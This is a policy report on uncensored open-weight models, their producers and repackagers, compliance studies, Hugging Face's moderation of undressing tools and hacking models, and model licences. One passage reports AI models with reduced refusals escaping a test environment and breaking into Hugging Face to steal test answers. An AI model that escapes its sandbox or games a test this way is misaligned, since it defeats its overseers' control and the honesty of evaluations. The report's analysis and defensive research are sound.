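Dolphin's documentation leaves safeguards to whoever uses or deploys the model. In *dolphin 2.2 70b*, Hartford warned that the model would comply even with unethical requests and advised people to add their own "alignment layer" before offering it as a service. The model card for *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* says that users set the system prompt and decide the alignment. Its example system prompt is "You are Dolphin, a helpful AI assistant," which sets no limits. A public chatbot that uses this prompt and adds nothing else lacks the alignment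 layer Hartford recommended.

The early Dolphin models still had some safeguards. When a 404 Media reporter asked one about suicide methods, it first gave a warning and a hotline number, but it answered the question when the reporter insisted.

### Who makes the models and who copies them

In September 2026, the AI security company 10a Labs published *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study of models like Dolphin and their repackaged copies. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything posted by 15 prolific accounts. It then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, which labelled 3,471 as original uncensored models and 8,164 as repackaged copies. Most of the rest were false hits.

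The people who make these models (producers) and the people who repackage them are largely separate groups. At least 1,055 accounts published originals and at least 1,011 published repackaged copies. Only 24% of the producers also repackaged models. Most producers (61%) published a single model, while repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. The largest of the three published 2,905 copies and takes requests from the public. 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate, and repackagers don't need to, because the originals are public.

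Some repackagers seek out uncensored models, while others convert them incidentally. The operator of the second-largest account chose models by searching for words associated with removed refusals. The third-largest account belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, 364 of them uncensored.

Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before automation and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, found over 6,000 models listed on Hugging Face under the name of one common removal method, up from about 600 in 2024.

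The new program accounts for only part of the increase. People used it to make about 54% of new originals in early 2026. The other 155 or so a month are still well above the old rate, though some of their producers may have used the program without saying so, since about a fifth of all originals have no indication of the method.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that connect to an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. Dolphin powers 30% of them. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, whose registry lets a developer add Dolphin with one command. Of all the applications, 43% mention Ollama in their READMEs and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began rising in mid-2025, several months before automation, so developers were probably responding more to easy installation than to the growing choice of models.

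General chatbots made up 37% of the applications, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The study classed 25% as malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It had no harmless category and classed the rest as ambiguous, even programs that summarise documents. Most of the applications were obscure, and together they had about 11,600 GitHub stars, an average of about seven each.

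The study's main weakness is that it relied on one pass by one AI classifier and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. Some of its numbers are also inconsistent. The study reports that uncensored models made up 6% of the student's output, but 364 out of 26,000 is 1.4%. The finding that repackaging is concentrated in a few accounts could hold even if many models were mislabelled, because the gap between the top accounts and the rest is so wide. The 25% figure is much less secure because it depends on how the classifier labelled each developer's intent.

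### What a takedown removes

10a Labs' average of 2.4 copies per original comes from 8,164 copies of 3,471 originals. The number of copies per original varies a lot. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies on other people's accounts, or about nine each.

| | Originals | Repackaged copies | Copies per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 3,471 | 8,164 | 2.4 |
| The most-copied producer | 192 | about 1,800 | 9.4 |
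| All other producers | 3,279 | about 6,360 | 1.9 |
| Whole collection without the account that had 936 copies | 3,471 | 7,228 | 2.1 |

If Hugging Face deleted all 192 of that producer's originals, the 1,800 copies, which are the versions that run most easily on a home computer, would stay online. Deleting the original would work much better for a model that nobody has copied. The average overstates how widely a model has spread, because one account can publish the same model in several formats.

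The second-largest repackager, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't report whether the site or the owner removed the account. The removal eliminated 11.5% of the copies and stopped the account from publishing more. It didn't affect other people's originals, the remaining 7,228 copies or anything users had already downloaded.

10a Labs writes that the account's 936 models "continue to persist as downstream copies", but gives no count from after the removal. Some of the models may have lost their only ready-to-run version. Anyone who wanted one back could have asked the largest repackager to convert the original again.

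10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply. Removing the three leading accounts would leave 3,959 copies, slightly more than one per original. Pursuing a handful of producers could not reduce the number of copies as much. But removing the accounts would also take down many ordinary models, including nearly all of the student's 26,000.

### How often uncensored models comply

A model with "uncensored" in its name may still refuse requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) collected 8,608 model repositories from Hugging Face up to 9 September 2025 and tested 20 modified models from them, along with five unmodified ones for comparison. This count includes both originals and copies, so the comparable figure from 10a Labs is 11,635. The search term "roleplay" probably brought in some models with their refusals intact.

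Each model received 50 requests, such as one for a phishing script aimed at elderly people. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier draft.) Compliance with requests for plainly harmful instructions rose from about zero to more than 75%. Compliance did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Only about 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense.

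GPT-5 judged the answers here too, but this time Sokhansanj checked its judgments by labelling 300 answers by hand. GPT-5's judgments of whether the model had complied matched those labels in 99.7% of cases, while another AI judge's matched in only 68.3%. That gap is a good reason to check 10a Labs' classifier in a similar way, although it sorted repositories and applications rather than judging answers.

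This test used a broad definition of "unsafe" that covered some requests about Chinese regulations and one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Partial answers also counted as compliance. The selection favoured large, recent models from each family, so 80% isn't the rate for the models people download most.

The study also counted downloads, which 10a Labs did not. The repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model. Five accounts received 60.6% of the repositories' downloads. The largest repackager in 10a Labs' study also had the largest share here, at 21.5%.

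Sokhansanj reports that compressed models were 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads. The download figure is inconsistent with the 21.5% share held by a single account that specialises in compressed copies. Sokhansanj identified compressed models from labels rather than the files themselves, and so may have missed many of them. Repackaging would matter less than 10a Labs believes if the 10.1% figure were right.

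### Venice.ai

Companies as well as hobbyists commission or distribute uncensored models. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 AI models, hired Dolphin's creator to make a version of a 24-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral. In a description reproduced in *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*, the Dolphin team calls it a collaboration to create "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B". OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) dates the release to 9 July 2025. Venice.ai made the model the default for all its users.

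OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025) advertised the model as refusing 2.2% of requests, compared with 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. The requests must have been chosen to provoke refusals, because Claude and GPT-4o-mini answer most of what people ask. The advertisement also promised that Venice did no filtering on its servers.

Hartford's essay had endorsed refusals on popular public services. Two years later, the Dolphin team helped Venice give every visitor to a public website a model that hardly ever refused, with no filter to compensate. This still fits Hartford's other principle, that whoever runs the service should decide, because Venice chose to have almost no refusals.

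10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of the model. Some were made by bartowski, who also repackaged Muse Glimmer, and some by two of the three largest repackagers. On GitHub, 77 projects use the model or Venice's paid service. At least one is a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. Venice paid for the model's development, and volunteers then distributed it through the same accounts they use for hobbyists' work.

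*Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* describes a second model that Venice has since ordered from the Dolphin team, for role-play. Venice also sells a version of Z.ai's GLM 4.7 that somebody made with the automated program. Such services were still unusual in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one uncensored model, probably Venice's, among the 529 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

### Should everyone be able to download them?

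Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote the program that automated the removal of refusals, and he describes this as removing "censorship". In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he says the program only turns a model into "an answering machine". He compares AI to a search engine in the NPR report and says criminals use AI because it is a tool.

Weidmann's other argument is that a few large companies shouldn't decide what an AI model may say. He fears that the powerful will stay powerful forever if only they have unrestricted models. This goes further than Hartford's point about owning a computer, because it would justify giving uncensored models even to people who have no particular use for them, so that governments and large companies aren't the only ones to have them.

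Critics generally accept that skilled people can remove refusals for themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, conceded this to Stokel-Walker but saw a large difference between a determined criminal removing refusals and a website offering the result to everyone. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at a research centre in Nebraska, worries more about encouragement than information. He told Michigan Public that some of these models respond cheerfully to plans for a bomb, and he imagined the effect on someone with no other social contact. Search engines don't offer that encouragement, so comparing the models to them doesn't address his concern.

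The harm the models have done is very hard to assess because people run them privately. The NPR report describes a few cases. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building, and a member of a cybercrime forum recommended Weidmann's program to someone who wanted to make scam calls. The evidence of benefits is just as anecdotal. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, lists cybersecurity research and catching criminals as legitimate uses, and Hunter suggests that police could simulate terrorist plots.

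Hartford defended a person's right to an answer and argued that knowing how to build a bomb is different from building one. But models released since then can also do part of the work themselves. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. Hartford's distinction is less reassuring when a model can write the attack as well as explain it.

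Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research with colleagues provided the scientific basis for the common method of removing refusals, takes neither side. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker. The research helped explain how models refuse, which is useful both to people who want to strengthen refusals and to people who want to remove them.

Hartford and Woodward disagree less than they seem to. Hartford wants public services to refuse dangerous requests, and Woodward doesn't expect takedowns to stop an expert. They differ over whether a beginner should be able to do a quick search and find a model whose refusals have already been removed. Hugging Face has taken down at least one such model, though Weidmann is working to keep his program available if hosts begin taking down such models in bulk.

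### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Supporters of open-weight models gained a widely quoted example in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first sent the records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

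Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own servers. The model completed an analysis in hours that would usually take days, and the stolen credentials mentioned in the records didn't leave the company during the analysis. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out that June.

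People quickly cited the story in arguments about AI. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble (Forlini 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, that the case showed how open models make cyber defence easier.

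Ng's conclusion is well founded, at least for this incident. Safeguards on a hosted model can block a defender's work during an attack, and running a capable model on the defender's own machines avoids this problem. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready.

The case offers much less support for uncensored models. Hugging Face says it used Z.ai's own release, which had whatever refusals Z.ai had trained into it. The incident also doesn't show that refusal training was the obstacle in the commercial models, because Hugging Face blames the providers' "safety guardrails", which could have been separate filters on their servers. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's use of the incident.

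Hugging Face at first suspected that the intruder was either a hosted model that somebody had tricked or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it was a group of OpenAI's own models, whose refusals the company had reduced to measure how well they could hack. The models had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The break-in therefore isn't evidence of harm from community-made uncensored models, though it illustrates a risk of reducing refusals. It also gives Weidmann a real example of a powerful company with less restricted models than the public can use.

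OpenAI has since offered defenders another kind of help by adding Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams more access to its models' hacking abilities. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, prefers open models because they let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His company's business depends on such models, but his objection is fair, since a firm under attack may not have time to apply for access. However, a small firm may not have the hardware to run an open model as large as GLM-5.2.

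## Hugging Face as host of undressing tools and uncensored models

Hugging Face hosts model files for download, including those of uncensored models. It also runs Spaces, small web front-ends that users build around models so that anyone can try them in a browser. In July 2026, it hosted over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026).

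A Space's author picks the model and writes the code, including any filter. Hugging Face usually runs that code on its own servers, including when someone uses the Space to undress a person in a photograph. GitHub, by contrast, only distributed ReActor's code, which people then ran on their own machines.

### The content policy

Hugging Face rewrote its content policy in June 2023 and named consent as a core value. It said it would intervene in disputes between users and model owners "only when necessary" (Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023)). The current version is dated 10 April 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a copy archived by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

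Hugging Face's policy bans any sexual content involving minors and sexual content made "without explicit consent". It also bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, as Stokel-Walker notes. It doesn't ban models merely for being uncensored. Whether a model is allowed depends on the purpose it was made for, much as GitHub judges deepfake software in context under *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*. Hugging Face's rules apply whatever a model's licence allows.

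A model's intended purpose is hard to determine from its weights. An uncensored model for novelists and one for hackers could be the same file under two names, so in practice most of the evidence of purpose comes from the name and description.

One clause instead covers what a model could be used to do, whatever its maker intended. Before uploading anything, users must "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. On a strict reading, this would cover many general-purpose image models. ConductAtlas labels the clause a rule for Australian users.

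Anyone can report a model or Space, and the report opens a public discussion (Hugging Face's *Moderation*). This public process is better suited to a dispute over a missing licence than to a woman reporting a model of herself. Hugging Face says it examines potential harm case by case. It can delete files, suspend accounts, make a model less visible, ask the owner to make it private, or gate it so that people must meet a condition before downloading it.

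The chipmaker Nvidia has announced that it will buy Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the deal has closed. Stokel-Walker wrote in November 2026 as if it had, though the Nvidia announcement linked in the article describes only a plan. Hugging Face's written policy was still dated April 2025 when ConductAtlas last captured it, on 21 October. Staff could enforce it more strictly or more loosely under a new owner even if the text stays the same.

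### Fake nudes of politicians

In June 2026, the AI news site Transformer revealed that one Hugging Face user had uploaded more than a dozen LoRAs for making fake nudes of people in and around American politics (*Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*). The targets included a former Trump cabinet official, a prominent woman in the White House, sitting members of Congress, a senior judge and well-known commentators. The file names showed that the LoRAs were meant for an image model that people use mainly for pornography. None of the LoRAs had an age check.

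Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of the links and had received no answer when it published.

Hugging Face had known about the problem for at least a year. In 2025, Transformer and 404 Media reported that it hosted hundreds of similar LoRAs of female celebrities. Transformer had just sent Hugging Face a list when the company's head of communications said that the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and encouraged people to report any they knew of, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face then removed some of the LoRAs but left others. In June 2026, most of the uploaders still appeared to have accounts, although some or all of their files had gone.

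These are easy cases under the policy. A LoRA that makes pornography of a named politician has no other use for staff to weigh, and its file name makes the purpose clear. In 2024, senior people at Hugging Face called such deepfakes a "massively harmful practice" in *Teen Vogue*. The most likely explanation for the LoRAs that stayed up is that the company waits for reports and does little searching of its own, but that can't explain the files that stayed up despite being on a journalist's list.

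### What AI Forensics measured

Two figures from the AI Forensics report were widely repeated. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, an article for The Next Web, reported that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools would undress a woman on request, and that only 3% of the tools audited had any moderation. These figures come from different tests on different samples.

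Bouchaud and Semenzin took the image-editing Spaces that ranked highest by default on Hugging Face on 25 June 2026 and identified the models behind them. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman, so that no real person was involved, and asked for a topless version in a plain six-word request with no tricks of wording. Seven of the nine models, each tested once, complied. The default ranking is by "relevance", which isn't the same as popularity.

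To get the 3% figure, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories, up to 100 per category, and kept those that produce images or video. They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to check each Space's source code for moderation added by its author. About 3% checked the finished picture or video, and none checked the user's request or the uploaded photo. The sample was nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published two days after the report, so 3% is about 15 Spaces.

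Most of those 15 or so relied on Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which dates from August 2022. Four years later, it was still nearly the only image filter that Spaces included.

Reading a Space's code won't reveal filtering done by an outside service that handles its requests. The researchers acknowledge that a language model may have misclassified some Spaces, but they give no error rate. A handful of mistakes would still leave the 3% figure low. The test of nine models gives a clear result for each model, but nine is a very small sample.

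The researchers also wanted to know what people ask for. They put up image-editing Spaces of their own, recorded the requests for a week and returned an error message every time, so that no picture was ever made. They received 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages, which another AI model sorted. By its labels:

- 73% of the requests were sexual. The rest were ordinary jobs such as removing a background.
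- Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, which works out at about three in five of all requests. Of the people targeted, 95% were women.
- 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. That is about 53 requests, or 4.9% of the total. A later note from AI Forensics says up to 4.5%.
- Recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of requests.

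It is doubtful that 73% is a minimum, although Bouchaud and Semenzin consider it one because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. Since every request failed, someone determined to get a nude picture may have reworded the request several times, and each version would have counted as a new submission. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded only the input, so they can't tell how many people made the 1,081 submissions. They checked only a subset of the labels by hand and couldn't tell how many of the people in the pictures were real.

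Even a much lower share would be alarming for a service that anyone can use for free. The figure on recognisable people is also why the celebrity LoRAs are only part of the problem. Someone has to train a LoRA on a particular person, so uploaders make them of people with an audience. An editing Space needs only one photo, so it can be used on private individuals such as a neighbour.

### "Not technically possible"

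Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how far developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Both statements appear in a letter from the Joint Economic Committee, in which Senator Margaret Hassan, relying on reporting by *WIRED*, asked what exactly had prevented such filtering or scanning. Hassan also asked who is responsible for preventing misuse of a Space: Hugging Face, the Space's author, the model's developer or any outside service involved. She requested answers by 20 August. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting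 illegal content online.

The company has a point that filtering is difficult, since a Space can contain almost any code and there is no single point where every request and image can be read. Replicate's website and Civitai's generator don't have this difficulty because each company controls how its models run.

AI Forensics replied in August by proposing to test Spaces instead of filtering their traffic. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, found that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a framework for building demos that also lets other programs send requests to them. Their system sends such requests to find Spaces that can undress people. In outline, such a test compares the face in the returned picture with the one in the original and checks whether the result is sexual. A picture in which the face has changed doesn't count,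 because it no longer shows an identifiable person. By the end of the month, the system had found several Spaces that could undress people.

They don't claim the check is foolproof. Somebody has to choose how similar two faces must be, and how to treat a picture that sexualises a woman without undressing her. The check also misses tools that generate images of a celebrity from a name alone, because there is no photo to compare. But a host could run it without reading any user's requests, which removes both the technical obstacle and a privacy objection. Even if Hugging Face's claim about platform-wide filtering is true, the company could still find the worst Spaces and switch them off.

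There is also an optional filter, a small classifier that scores the risk that an editing request would sexualise somebody. The account that published it, hfmlsoc, appears to belong to Hugging Face's machine learning and society team. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes the first version as a minimal step, light enough not to slow a demo down. The second version, Hugging Face's *ncii-guard-v02*, had about 31,000 downloads in a month, but this is not a count of the Spaces that use it, because one Space may download it repeatedly.

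In a test, the second version at its middle setting caught 60 of 70 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 9 of 910 harmless ones. It missed 30% of harmful requests when the developers disguised the wording. It works only in English and does not analyze the photo. The documentation recommends using it as one signal for human review and advises against using it to block requests automatically, but a hobbyist's free demo has no human reviewer.

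The filter therefore has the same weakness that Stable Diffusion's checker had in new front-ends, because it is missing unless the author adds it. Hugging Face has owned Gradio since 2021, so it could build such a filter into Gradio's image-editing components and turn it on by default. Authors could remove it, but many of the 97% without moderation probably never considered adding any.

### Switching off a Space, deleting a file

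In 2022, Hugging Face had to decide what to do about GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive forum. The company did not yet have a content policy that covered the case. It first disabled the box where visitors could try the model and the one-click launch buttons. People who knew how to run a model could still download it until the company later blocked access to the files as well.

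Hugging Face has more control over a Space than over a model file. If it stops a Space, the tool stops working for everyone using it there. The company can also test a Space while it runs, or make a filter a condition of running it. With a file, it can do little beyond stopping further downloads from its own site, since copies persist elsewhere. Gating a file may put off casual visitors and leave a record of who asked for it, but it doesn't affect what people do with the file once they have it.

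Hugging Face does not fully control Spaces either, because their developers can move the code to another account or host. But it has more power over them than over tools that take more skill to use. After a move, somebody has to pay for the computing, and people who relied on a free page in a browser have to find the new one. Judging by the AI Forensics requests, the users of these Spaces mostly want a quick result from a single photo.

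### Uncensored models for hacking

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed, according to Stokel-Walker. The article's claim that these models could help almost anyone launch a cyberattack is too sweeping. Uploaders choose the tags, which describe missing refusals rather than hacking ability. Many uncensored models are small, meant for role-play or general chat, and would be of little help to an attacker.

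A few uncensored models are more concerning because their base models have become so capable. Anthropic's tests in September showed that GLM-5.3 is one of these capable base models. In early October, Hugging Face took down a modified GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive cyber use.

It left up another version by the same user, without those words in the name, which people can download after accepting conditions. The uploader says it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Under a policy about purpose, the difference in names might explain that decision, but it can't explain why other models Stokel-Walker found were left up. One of them, a modified GLM-5.3 from a different account, is described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers say they tested it on producing ransomware and programs that secretly record what people type. It's hard to see how that differs from a model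 designed to generate malicious code. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the rest.

In an older case with the same pattern, Hugging Face removed several models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but kept equivalent ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. For one removal, a co-founder cited the company's rule against impersonating people without consent, which would have applied equally to Biden.

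### Research models and consistent rules

Offensive security is an ordinary profession in which companies hire people to attack their systems and report the weak points, and those people need tools that work. In *Active Malware or Exploits*, GitHub defends hosting such tools because they have educational value and bring a net benefit to the security community. It assumes good intentions and restricts dual-use projects only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. Hugging Face has particular reason to sympathise, since refusals by hosted models delayed its own staff during the July break-in.

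The undressing filter is a less obvious example. To train it, its developers needed a thousand sample requests of the kind it should catch. Safety training prevented the large open-weight models they tried from writing these requests, so they used a version of Grok, xAI's model. People who build defences often need a model that will produce what they are defending against. An uncensored model on a public host is convenient for this, particularly for researchers without a budget.

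George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said at a conference in Barcelona that open-weight models had put frontier capability within anyone's reach, "regardless of intent". He later told Stokel-Walker that uncensored models were "certainly problematic". CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, but Kurtz is right about intent, because a download page can't distinguish a hospital's security tester from someone planning to extort the hospital.

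Neither argument justifies removing one model and leaving a nearly identical one. If Hugging Face believes that hacking models do more good than harm, the October removal needlessly deprived defenders of a tool. If it believes the opposite, the removal protected hardly anybody, because visitors could find a substitute on the same site. Uploaders also learn from selective enforcement to choose blander names, which would leave the models just as dangerous and deprive staff of their clearest evidence of a model's purpose.

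Hugging Face could treat different kinds of uncensored models differently and still be consistent. Sexual LoRAs of real people lack the research justification that security tools have, and the company could search for them by name and delete them. Hacking models are better candidates for gating, if access requires more than ticking a box. The present policy of leaving ordinary uncensored chat models up is defensible, given how many people want them for fiction or to avoid false refusals.

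Hugging Face could also give a reason when it removes something, as Civitai has done since August 2026. The uploader of the GLM-5.3 model would then know whether the company objected to the model itself or to three words in its name.

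## What model licences require of people who pass a model on

Hugging Face's rules stop mattering once a file leaves the site, but a licence is supposed to stay with the file. It sets the terms on which a rights holder lets other people use, change and share a model. Some licences contain use restrictions, which forbid things like harassment. Some also contain a pass-on duty, which requires anyone who shares the model to bind the next person to the same restrictions. A few contain a preservation duty, which requires people to keep a particular safeguard, such as a content filter.

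A use restriction, such as a ban on harassment, doesn't forbid someone from packaging a model without its filter, because packaging alone isn't a banned use. Only a duty to preserve safeguards would forbid it, and most licences don't include one.

### Is removing a filter a breach?

Stable Diffusion came out under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which lists forbidden uses in an attachment. These include breaking the law, exploiting minors, spreading false information to hurt someone, harassing people and giving medical advice, but not pornography as such. Anyone who distributes the model, or a version of it, must include these restrictions in their own terms as an "enforceable provision" and supply a copy of the licence.

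The Stable Diffusion licence doesn't mention the safety checker, so deleting the checker isn't a breach, but harassing a classmate with the model's pictures is, whether or not the checker is on. Hugging Face's Diffusers library gave programmers a different impression. When they turned the checker off, it displayed a warning to abide by the licence and not to expose unfiltered results in public services. The advice about public services was Hugging Face's own and doesn't correspond to any term of the licence.

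Two other clauses are hard to apply to a model that people run at home. One reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", which nobody can do to a file on someone else's computer. The other requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but many stayed with version 1.5 after the developers of version 2 filtered sexual images out of its training data.

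Meta's licences for Llama 2, 3 and 4 incorporate an acceptable use policy. People who redistribute a Llama model must include a copy of the licence and an attribution notice. The policy for Llama 3.2, from September 2024, forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", and Llama 4's policy has the same wording. On a plain reading, removing the refusals from either model is a breach, even if the person who does it never uses the modified model for a harmful request. Llama 2's policy had no such rule.

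The Llama wording appears in a list of ways to break the law or violate other people's rights, so a modifier could claim that it covers only removals that do one of those things. It is also unclear whether the wording applies to a packager who leaves out Llama Guard, Meta's separate guard model, since someone who never had the guard model hasn't removed it.

Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models impose a duty on anyone who passes a model on, much like Stable Diffusion's. The accompanying policy forbids sexual content made for gratification and "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". A downloaded Gemma model has refusal training but no separate filter, so to apply the ban on overriding filters, Google would have to argue that refusal training counts as one.

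Black Forest Labs comes closest to requiring people to preserve a model's safeguards. It publishes some FLUX image models under Apache 2.0 and others under a non-commercial licence. Since 2025, the non-commercial licence has required anyone who uses or distributes the model either to maintain filters against unlawful or infringing content or to have the output reviewed before it goes to anyone else. They may replace the company's filter with another, but running a public service with neither a filter nor a review is a breach. Someone who keeps every picture private could argue that nothing needs review yet.

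| Licence | Forbidden uses | What a redistributor must pass on | Is removing a filter or refusals a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion 1) | Yes | The use restrictions, as an enforceable term, and the licence | No |
| Llama 3.2 and 4 | Yes | The licence and an attribution notice | Probably, for refusals; unclear for a separate guard model |
| Gemma terms (earlier models) | Yes | The use restrictions, as an enforceable term, and the licence | Possibly; the wording concerns "safety filters" |
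| FLUX non-commercial licence | Yes | The licence | Yes, if neither another filter nor a review replaces it |
| GLM-5.3 | None | The copyright and permission notice | No |
| Apache 2.0 | None | The licence, existing notices and a note of changed files | No |

The strictest of these terms are becoming less common among large Western developers. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta both switched to Apache 2.0 in 2026. Removing the refusals from Muse Glimmer therefore does not breach its licence, but removing them from the older Llama 4 probably does.

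Some Chinese developers, by contrast, are adding restrictions after a permissive period. DeepSeek licensed R1 under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0, and many Chinese companies chose one of the two in 2025. But Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model or fine-tuning of it to reach a commercial agreement with its developer. MiniMax M3's licence requires such an agreement above a certain revenue and also prohibits some uses. Most of these new terms protect the developer's income. A developer that charges hosting companies for a licence gains some power over them, but need not use it to preserve safeguards.

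### The program has its own licence

A model's licence covers its weights, and a front-end's licence covers its code. For example, llama.cpp is under the MIT licence, but someone who opens a Llama 4 file in it is still bound by whatever they agreed with Meta. Meta's terms don't limit what people do to llama.cpp's code. Similarly, Stable Diffusion's licence didn't cover AUTOMATIC's deletion of the image filter from AUTOMATIC1111, because that was a change to the program.

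AUTOMATIC1111 uses the Affero General Public License (AGPL), a stricter variant of the GPL. Anyone who distributes a changed version must share its source code under the same licence, and anyone who lets the public use a changed version over a network must also offer those users the code.

As written, the AGPL doesn't let a maintainer require forks to keep a filter. Section 7 lists the extra conditions a maintainer may add, such as preserving author credits or marking altered versions as different from the original, but keeping a feature isn't one of them. People who receive the program may remove any added restriction that isn't on the list.

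A dispute over database software has made this last rule less certain. Neo4j had added a commercial restriction to the AGPL, and a federal court in California held that licensees could not remove it, because Neo4j owned the copyright and could set its own terms. The defendant appealed, and the Free Software Foundation, which wrote the AGPL, filed a brief arguing that users may remove such restrictions. Even under the court's reasoning, a maintainer can add such a term only if they own all the code or have the other contributors' consent. The deepfake project that Widder and colleagues studied had many anonymous contributors, so it could hardly have added one.

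The AGPL makes it harder to remove a filter secretly. If a company runs a modified version of AUTOMATIC1111 as a public website, visitors are entitled to that version's source code and can check whether it filters anything. A maintainer can also use trademark law to stop an unfiltered fork from using the original name.

Maintainers who want more control can write their own licence. Open WebUI's maintainers did so in April 2025 to protect their brand. Under their licence, anyone serving more than 50 users needs permission to remove the program's name and logo. A licence could protect a nudity filter in the same way, but it would no longer be open source in the usual sense.

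FaceFusion's maintainers list a different licence on their badge, OpenRAIL-AS, which applies the approach of Stable Diffusion's licence to software. The "A" and "S" stand for application and source code. The standard OpenRAIL terms don't forbid changes to the code, so a fork without FaceFusion's nudity classifier could comply with them as long as nobody used it for a forbidden purpose. People who obtained FaceFusion's code in 2023 received it under the MIT licence, and a later change of licence doesn't cancel that permission.

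### From GLM-5.3 to a copy of a copy

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and earlier models under the MIT licence, but published GLM-5.3 under its own licence. *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, by the Italian company noze (2026), describes the new licence as a short text in English and Chinese that follows MIT almost word for word. The licence covers the weights, the configuration files and the code for running and training the model. People may modify all of these, fine-tune the model and sell the result.

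The one added condition applies to companies that sell access to the model or fine-tuning of it in a way that gives customers real control over inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion in any twelve months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use of GLM-5.3 or its derivatives. Products that build the model into specific features are exempt, as are services that only relay requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

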